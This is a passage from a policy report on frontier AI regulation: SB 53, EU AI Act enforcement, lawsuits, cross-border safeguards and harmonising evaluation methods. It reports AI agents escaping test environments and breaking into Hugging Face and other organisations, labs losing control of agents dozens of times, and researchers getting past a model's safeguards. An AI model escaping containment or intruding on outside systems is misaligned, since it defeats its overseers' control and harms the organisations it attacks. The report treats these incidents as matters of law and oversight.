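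An early dispute under SB 53 arose from ambiguous wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul pledges, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattacks. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

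OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it judged GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI may have meant this when it wrote the framework, but a company that can settle what its own ambiguous text means after building the model has much more freedom than one that wrote a clear rule. The Midas Project could not seek the fine in court, because only the attorney general can.

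The main counterargument is that the statutes set minimum content, so a company that omits a required topic breaks the law. A framework under SB 53 must cover how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights, among other topics, and New York will require more detail. The ban on false statements also limits what a company can gain from vagueness, because a vague framework doesn't protect a company that lies about what it did.

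These rules do more to make companies publish commitments than to make those commitments specific, since SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach but mostly lets it decide how strict that approach will be. The EU has less of this problem because the Code of Practice sets some of the requirements itself. A signatory must at least protect its models against outside attackers who do not work for a state and against insiders, which under the Code include a model that tries to copy itself out. A company would not lower that minimum by rewriting its framework.

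### The Commission's first cases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That summer, an Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and got into three outside organisations. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent its first requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office had found insufficient.

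On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had also wanted to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

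The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not cover what happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters raised this point about the Hugging Face attack in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Weil, a law firm, advises that models a company uses only internally are generally outside the Act, provided they are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect the rights of individuals.

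Others read the exemption more narrowly. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that it does not cover a model that a developer uses internally. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle, and the associated duties, to begin with the large pre-training run, usually months before release. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

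Neither reading clearly fits the facts of the OpenAI case. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". This implies that other models had smaller roles, and OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for any it had already released. The exemption also excludes testing in "real world conditions", which could describe what happened on Hugging Face's servers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it may not apply to an unintended escape.

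People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission may not have to treat the attack itself as the violation. As signatories of the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic must assess the risks of models they intend to offer in the EU during development. The Commission could argue that a company that failed to foresee an escape had not assessed the risks properly, even if the test that led to the escape was exempt.

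Under the broad reading of the exemption, a developer could owe the EU detailed duties for a model it sells and none for a stronger model it is testing with fewer safeguards. But under a very narrow reading, regulators could second-guess routine experiments that never leave the laboratory. The choice of reading will also affect which incidents are reported to the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

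### California's suit against OpenAI

California avoided the question of research exemptions by using older laws when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, perhaps because SB 53 is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack. Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework promised safeguards during development only for models at its Critical threshold. California could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

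The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed safeguards from them and missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said that it found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

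In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, since any computer connected to the internet could be a target. The claim does not require a broken promise, so a company that had never signed a safety pledge could face the same one.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit also seeks civil penalties, which the unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation. The total could still be large if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation. But a court order could do more for safety than the money, because it could specify how OpenAI must contain and monitor its models.

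OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

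Pusateri's point about OpenAI being singled out deserves an answer, since the suit names only OpenAI even though Anthropic's model also broke into outside organisations. There may be good reasons for naming only OpenAI, such as the scale of the attack or the company's alleged failure to notice it. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September, also mentioned continued monitoring of the whole industry's compliance with state law. Still, prosecutors choose their cases, so two companies can face very different consequences for similar conduct in the same state.

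Companies can also face different consequences in different states. Boone counts at least eight states that had already sued OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, also targets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, four times the Californian figure, on grounds that include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that its product was safe.

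Private parties have also sued over the Hugging Face attack. Duball describes a class action in San Francisco whose plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against unauthorised computer access. They cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. People who cannot sue for SB 53's fines may therefore still be able to use it to support claims under other laws.

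Deception claims have the same weakness as fines for breaking a framework, because a company that promises less gives prosecutors fewer statements to call misleading. Negligence and nuisance claims don't give companies this reason to promise less, but a court usually can't act until someone has been harmed or is in danger of harm.

### Contracts and reputation

A contract can make a safety promise enforceable without a new law. For example, a hospital could require an AI supplier to report security breaches within two days, and could end the contract if the supplier failed to. But patients at another hospital would normally have no right to enforce that promise, and small customers rarely have the bargaining power to get such a promise themselves.

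California negotiated safety terms directly with OpenAI in 2025. The company needed to settle the attorney general's concerns about its restructuring because a nonprofit controlled it and the state oversees charities. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the state secured concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety and stay in California. Few other governments have such leverage over an American developer, although any government can ask for safety terms when it buys AI services.

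The White House's "morally binding" Joint Commitment relies mostly on reputation for enforcement. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that Trump's list of agencies that could deal with bad actors included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI.

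The six companies promised to keep their models from breaking into computer systems, but the Joint Commitment provides no fine, court order or way to keep a model off the market if one of them fails. That failure could still lead to a lawsuit in California or an investigation in Brussels. A state could also use the Joint Commitment as evidence of deception if a company falsely claimed in public to be following it.

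Reputation probably matters most to companies that market themselves as careful or that need investors' trust. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Reputation has had much less effect on Mistral and Zhipu, which still lacked their promised safety frameworks in June 2026.

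## Why safeguards and access differ between countries

A company that adds a safeguard to satisfy one regulator has to decide whether to add it for everyone else. When its models may be subject to several laws, it is sometimes cheapest to offer a single version that meets the strictest of them. At other times the company saves money by offering a laxer version wherever the law allows it. A government can also make this decision for the company, as the US government did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two newest models.

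### When companies follow the strictest rule everywhere

In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) used that name for the spread of EU rules through markets. She argued that the EU can shape business practice around the world without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Companies that want to sell to Europeans have to follow European rules, and many then find it easier to follow them everywhere.

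*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions that must hold for companies to apply EU rules worldwide. The EU must have a large market, officials who can write and enforce rules, and a willingness to make those rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumer markets meet this condition better than capital does, because investors can move their money to another country but a company cannot move its European customers. Finally, following separate standards in separate markets must be illegal, technically impossible or too expensive.

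Bradford calls it a de facto effect when companies choose to apply the EU rule abroad. Those companies may then lobby their own governments to adopt the rule, so that local competitors face the same costs. If the governments agree, the effect becomes de jure, and people abroad gain a legal right to protection that companies previously provided voluntarily.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to AI while the AI Act was still a draft. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. They estimated the EU made up at least 15% of the world's AI market, which gives large companies a strong reason to stay. A company that stays then compares what it would earn outside the EU by selling the compliant version there with what it would earn by selling a separate one.

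In the simplest case, a company splits its product if applying the strict rule in all its laxer markets would cost more than keeping separate versions. Suppose a company sells in the EU and in four countries with laxer rules, and separate versions would cost it €5 million a year. If the EU's safeguard would cost €2 million a year in each of the four countries, or €8 million in total, the company splits its product and saves €3 million a year. If the safeguard would cost only €1 million in each country, or €4 million in total, the company uses the strict version everywhere and saves €1 million a year. The break-even point is €1.25 million per country.

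The protection people get can therefore depend on other countries' laws. In the €2 million case, if two of the four countries adopted the EU's rule, using the strict version in the other two would cost €4 million, less than the €5 million for separate versions. The company would then use the strict version everywhere, and people in those other two countries would get the safeguard even though their own governments don't require it. People can also lose a safeguard when the company expands. At €1 million per country, entering two more lax markets would raise the total to €6 million, more than the cost of separate versions, so the company would use the laxer version in all six.

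The costs in this example include lost sales, which are hard to predict. A safeguard that often blocks harmless requests may drive customers to a competitor, while one that customers see as a sign of quality could pay for itself. Keeping separate versions has hidden costs too. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the company may have to maintain two production processes, document both, and work out which customers should get which version. It may also face criticism for a double standard.

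### Which safeguards a company can divide

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that whether a company offers different versions of a product in different countries depends a lot on how early in development the versions have to diverge, which they call forking. Tesla forked late when it changed its driver-assistance system to meet new European rules, using a software update that reduced the system's functions in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged. A notice telling people they are talking to a chatbot is just as easy to add in one country and leave out in another.

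A rule about training data can force a company to fork early, because it may have to train a second model. By one estimate, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million to train. That alone is close to the whole €5 million in the example, and today's frontier models use far more computing power.

| Safeguard | Can it vary by country? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, and filters on requests and answers | Easily | They run outside the model, so the company can switch them on by location |
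| Limits on who may use a model | Usually | Companies can check location fairly cheaply, but nationality is much harder |
| Human review and monitoring | Yes | Costs rise with the number of users, so doing less abroad saves money |
| Refusals that the model learns in training | At a cost | The company has to train, test and maintain a second version |
| Tests for dangerous abilities during training | No | Every country's version comes from the same model |
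| Security of model weights | No | A thief can run stolen weights anywhere |
| Safeguards on weights released for download | Not after release | People run their own copies, beyond the company's control |

Safeguards that can't be limited to one country also protect people in countries with no AI law. For example, a company that keeps copies of its model weights in several data centres has to secure all of them, because a thief could target the least secure one.

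Filters are the safeguard that people in countries without rules are most likely to lack. They may be nearly as likely to lack human review, because a company that needs reviewers in proportion to its users saves money on each country it leaves out. Automation could weaken this incentive by making it cheap to monitor another country.

Once a company releases a model's weights, copies will circulate even in countries where it refuses to offer the download. An effective rule therefore has to apply before release, when there is still only one model to test and one decision to make about releasing it.

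### Grok's two rules for images

In January 2026 xAI used both approaches in the same announcement. Its chatbot Grok had a "spicy mode" that let users make sexually explicit images, and people had used Grok to undress women and children in photos. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images made with Grok and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Most of those people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors.

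Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, announced an investigation on 12 January, and California announced its own on 14 January.

In new rules published late on 14 January, the social media platform X, where many people use Grok, said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to all users in every country. But X blocked users from *generating* images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". It also said that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images, so that it could hold people who abused the tool accountable.

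When the Associated Press checked the next morning, free users could still open the editing tool on X and on Grok's website and app, according to *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026). A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis.

These findings show that the limit to paying subscribers was not yet working. They are weaker evidence about the other two rules. Kurtenbach does not report that the agency managed to undress a real person in a photo, and the Californian result would break the location rule only if the images showed real people and were illegal there. The location rule's wording also left a gap, because X applied it to the Grok account and to Grok within X without mentioning the separate website and app.

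The larger problem is that a location block depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture is. In Law Society Gazette's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026), Rachel Morrogh, chief executive of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, said that users in countries without a ban could presumably still alter images of people in countries that have one. She also said that users could easily get round the restrictions. Someone in a country without a ban could make a sexualised picture of an Irish woman and post it where her colleagues in Dublin would see it, even if Irish law had led Grok to block such pictures for users in Ireland.

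The splitting rule may explain why a company might choose this arrangement. A filter that checks location is cheap, and a worldwide ban could lose it subscribers. A more respectable argument for location blocks is that countries disagree about which pictures are acceptable, and few people would want the strictest country's views on swimwear to apply everywhere. That argument is much stronger for pictures of invented people than for pictures of real people who have not agreed to them.

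The British government welcomed the announced change, but Ofcom continued its investigation. The European Commission said it would assess whether the changes effectively protected people in the EU.

### OpenAI's single document for two laws

By contrast, OpenAI published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It serves as both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) described it as explaining how the company's practices fit emerging legal requirements.

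The document covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SB 53 does not require companies to cover manipulation. The document includes it because of the EU, so Californians can read about that risk too. SB 53 also influenced the document, which uses the law's figures for deaths and damage to define a severe harm.

For each risk except manipulation, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger. The second tier for weapons, for example, closely matches the High threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. These tiers and safeguards are set for each model rather than each market, so a user in Brazil should benefit from them as much as a user in France.

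OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not set out finished tiers. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over time. But the shared document's commitments are therefore weakest on manipulation, the risk that only the EU requires companies to address.

Legal responsibility remains divided between OpenAI OpCo LLC, which must comply with SB 53 in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which must comply with the Code in the EU, where its board oversees the risks. Some duties apply only to models under the AI Act. For example, if OpenAI has reason to think its justification for accepting such a model's risks no longer holds, it will reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate.

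California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so the single document could still make European requirements enforceable there. For example, the framework includes a promise, based on a procedure in the EU's Code, that OpenAI would break if it deployed a model after finding its remaining risk unacceptable. OpenAI has kept the EU-only duties separate in the text, which limits this effect.

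The document also separates what the law requires from what OpenAI says it does voluntarily. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in use and covers the voluntary practices. OpenAI says this framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and may use different definitions. The separation also keeps the voluntary commitments out of the document that regulators enforce, though OpenAI does not give that as its reason.

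In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) expects EU rules to spread through compliance documents. A compliance team can prepare documents for Europe alone or a shared set that other regulators can also use. If the shared set costs less than separate ones, the EU's requirements spread even to countries that never adopt them. Christoph thinks this will work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer local requirements, even expensive ones, because such requirements help train local evaluators.

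### How far European rules have spread

Privacy law offers the best precedent, and the results are mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study that found 58% of popular websites gave American users two rights from the EU's data protection law, the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. American law did not generally require this, so the EU law had a large effect. But the other 42% did not offer American users both rights, although many of them presumably had European visitors.

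The evidence for the AI Act is weaker. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation looked at 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. But only 13% of all the companies had any AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act, so the 47% represents about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample.

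A company can also cite the Act without applying it outside Europe. Some of the 96 companies sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway, and the figures do not show whether they use the same safeguards at home. The foundation concluded that the effect "is not yet broad-based". Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having a clear AI plan and board oversight, perhaps because companies that mention a foreign law tend to be larger or more careful to begin with.

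The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies responded to EU rules by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe.

A company can also delay or withhold a product in a market with strict rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US availability, 11% of the releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

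GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law rather than AI safety law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. That is only weak reassurance, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for just ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

Most of these delays had little effect on Europeans' access to the best models. The longest gap GovAI found for a top-ranked model was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU. European developers could use that model through its programming interface from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI concluded that American national security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

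### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

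The government had demanded different treatment for Americans and foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. This is an extreme case of Bradford's point about conduct that is hard to divide.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model had identified software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, many weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model tested could produce the same code. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

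The government had some reason to act quickly. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable was the same model with safeguards added. Officials had just learned that those safeguards had a weakness, and its extent was uncertain. But nationality is a poor guide to who would misuse the model. The order would have cut off a German hospital's security team while leaving access open to an American criminal.

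Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other partners, including foreign ones. Foreign defenders therefore waited longer than some American ones for a tool meant to help them find flaws before attackers did.

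The government attached conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work had been to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

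The episode also changed the safeguards in other countries. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and released Fable worldwide with it. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, including those from programmers in India and Brazil, as a result of talks between an American company and its government. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought such a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU, but here it came about through an order rather than a law.

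Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. In a second case, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

### Which governments can test a model before release

The United States has the widest access to unreleased models. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. An executive order President Trump signed in June also lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Both arrangements are voluntary, but a company that has seen the order against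 Anthropic may not feel entirely free to refuse.

After the controls ended, Anthropic promised its home government more. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give American officials early access to the models and their safeguards, along with staff support and computing power for testing. It will also tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards and share its misuse reports with them before publication. Anthropic has so far made these promises only to the American government, though it hopes they will become a template for cooperation between countries.

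Britain also tests some models early. Its AI Security Institute, the US government and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none of them found a way to bypass the safeguards broadly. The US government still ordered the model offline three days after launch, so early access did not make its later decisions predictable.

The EU relies more on legal powers, including the AI Office's new power to ask for access to models (Axios, *Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). Companies that signed the Code of Practice send risk reports before a release so that officials can check their reasoning, but officials would need the model itself to find a danger that a company had missed.

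| | How it gets access | What it can do before a release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Agreements with five developers; voluntary executive order | Test the model, and in Anthropic's case its safeguards |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary cooperation | Test some models and safeguards |
| European Union | AI Act and Code of Practice | Read the developer's risk report; ask for access to the model |

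Other governments mostly depend on what these three or the companies tell them. The three work on shared testing methods with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea through an international network of government testing bodies. But good methods are of limited use to a government that cannot access a model until its citizens are already using it. That government can still discover that a safeguard works badly in a local language, but too late to ask for a fix before launch.

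### The same safeguard in different languages

A company can apply identical safeguards everywhere and still protect people unequally, because a filter or refusal that works in English may work less well in Swahili. Members of the international network, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested this in 2025. The other participants came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

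*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes tests of two models with downloadable weights in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and tested how well the safeguards withstood attempts to defeat them. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

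The reliability of the scoring also varied. Both people and another language model judged the answers, and their judgments did not always match. An automated judge that misreads Telugu could make a safeguard look better or worse than it is, so some of the measured differences may come from the judge. The test also covered only two models, so it provides little evidence about the size of the gaps in the leading commercial products of late 2026.

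Even a small difference in how well a safeguard works across languages can matter. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous requests in English and 97% in Telugu. It then lets through 10 of every 1,000 such requests in English and 30 in Telugu, three times as many. For a risk such as help with weapons, a failure in one language can endanger people who don't speak it.

Splitting the product does not reduce this cost, because each language still needs its own translations, test questions and fluent reviewers. The expense is easy to justify for French or Japanese, which bring in many paying customers, and harder for a language whose speakers are mostly poor. A company could hold a model back from a country until it supports the local language properly, and GovAI lists language support among the reasons for a few of the delays it found. This would make people there safer from the model's mistakes,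 but they would go without its benefits while people elsewhere used it.

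## What common rules and test methods would require

Governments can narrow these differences without agreeing on everything at once. Two countries can set different speed limits but both measure speed in kilometres per hour. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules". For frontier AI, that overlap could come at any of five layers.

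| Layer | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois | Definitions shared with the EU, South Korea or China |
| Scope and thresholds | A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in South Korea and the three states | Agreement with the EU, which uses 10²⁵; a common level of danger at which companies must act |
| Test methods | Agreed practices for automated tests; shared testing software | Agreed methods for testing agents, safeguards and the help a model gives novices |
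| Report formats | A G7 questionnaire; the model report in the EU's Code of Practice | A template that regulators in several countries accept |
| Duties | Safety frameworks and incident reports in the EU and the three states | A common duty to halt or to admit outside testers; common reporting deadlines |

Countries can adopt common rules without common test methods, or the reverse. If two countries require a test for biological risks but choose different tests, a company operating in both has to run two tests, and the results are hard to compare. If they share a test but only one requires it, results from the two countries can still be compared. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standard tests would make it cheaper to operate across borders even if some governments made them compulsory and others left them voluntary.

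Agreeing on scope is harder than it looks because the choice of threshold determines which developers have duties. CSIS cites estimates that about 15 models fall between the EU's and California's thresholds. Their developers could gain duties in California if it adopted the EU's threshold, or lose duties in the EU if it adopted California's.

### Why the same test gives different results

Even a shared test can produce different results for the same model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), explains many of the reasons. NAAIMES is the group of government testing bodies that ran the multilingual tests in 2025.

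Testers may be working with different versions of the same model. A company that hosts a model can store its weights less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in at once, and either change can make the model less capable. Testers may also differ in whether they have access to a version without safeguards. A version with safeguards on may refuse a question it could have answered, so a tester who counts refusals as failures will underestimate what the model knows.

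Results also depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. They can reword the questions, give the model tools or let it reason for longer. Too little effort produces a score that is too low. But repeatedly adjusting the prompts on the same questions used for the final score makes that score too high, so NAAIMES suggests reserving perhaps 20–30% of the questions for the final run.

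Scoring adds more variation. A model that solves each question half the time scores 50% with one attempt per question, but 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) with three independent attempts if one success is enough. Another language model often marks essay answers, and a different marker may give different grades.

Finally, test results can vary by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites an experiment in which ten runs of one science test gave noisy results.

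### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a 200-question test of laboratory skills useful for making biological weapons. Two competent testers examine the same model.

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Public, with filters | Supplied by the developer, without filters |
| Reasoning effort | Default | Highest |
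| Correct answers | 104 | 126 |
| Score | 52% | 63% |
| 95% confidence interval | 45% to 59% | 56% to 70% |

In Tester A's run, the filters block 20 questions, which are scored as wrong. Removing the filters lets the model answer 12 of them correctly, raising its total from 104 to 116 correct answers, or 58%. Longer reasoning adds ten correct answers on the other questions, raising the total to 126, or 63%. Either change alone would leave the model below the threshold.

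The confidence intervals come from the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. For Tester A this is √(0.52 × 0.48/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score. Tester A's whole interval is below 60%, so Tester A could report with apparent confidence that the model is under the threshold. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for the filters or the reasoning effort, which caused the whole difference in this example.

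Tester B cannot be sure either, because 60% is inside B's interval. B would need about 1,000 questions, five times as many, to show that a model scoring 63% was really above 60%. Good questions about dangerous laboratory work are expensive to write.

Tester A measured what an ordinary user could get from the public product, and Tester B measured something closer to what someone who stole the model's weights could get. Neither made a mistake, but the law has to specify which of these it covers. It also has to specify what happens when the uncertainty interval includes the 60% threshold. A cautious law would require the safeguards unless the whole interval was below 60%, and a lenient one would require them only if the whole interval was above it. Tester B's result would trigger the safeguards under the cautious law but not the lenient one, so two countries could use the same test, settings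 and threshold and still reach opposite decisions.

### What the International Network has agreed

The Network's ten members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of points of agreement in February 2026. The list is in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the Network.

Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, whether that is a model's best or typical performance, and choose test conditions to match. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check their results for errors, state how uncertain they are, and describe each evaluation separately. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Evaluators should also consider how models perform in other languages and cultures.

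If Testers A and B had followed these practices, a reader could have seen why their scores differed, but the testers could still have chosen different settings. Under the Network's July guidance, scoring should always be comparable, but testers may vary prompts and settings because a prompt that works well for one model may make another perform poorly. This flexibility is scientifically sensible, but a regulator who needs a single answer still has to specify the settings itself.

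The agreement is also tentative. The day after UK AISI's US counterpart joined the statement, its parent agency, NIST (2026), called the result a "preliminary consensus" and promised to keep advocating for American interests in the Network.

Members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
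- which details they should keep secret
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test whole AI systems, including the tools and filters around a model

Three members have since offered answers to some of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advises evaluators to start with the decision their results will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute covers the testing of whole systems. Canada's argues for being as open as possible but withholding material such as test questions about weapons and details of how to defeat safeguards. This makes harmonisation difficult, because the tests that governments most need to compare are also the riskiest to publish.

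The July guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, and how to interpret results. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on how much a model helps people, which Anthropic could not determine from its quick tests. Governments have therefore agreed much more about the cheapest kind of test than about the evidence needed to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

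The Network plans to address AI agents next. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which members have already tried out shared methods for testing agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

### RAND's proposal for a European task force

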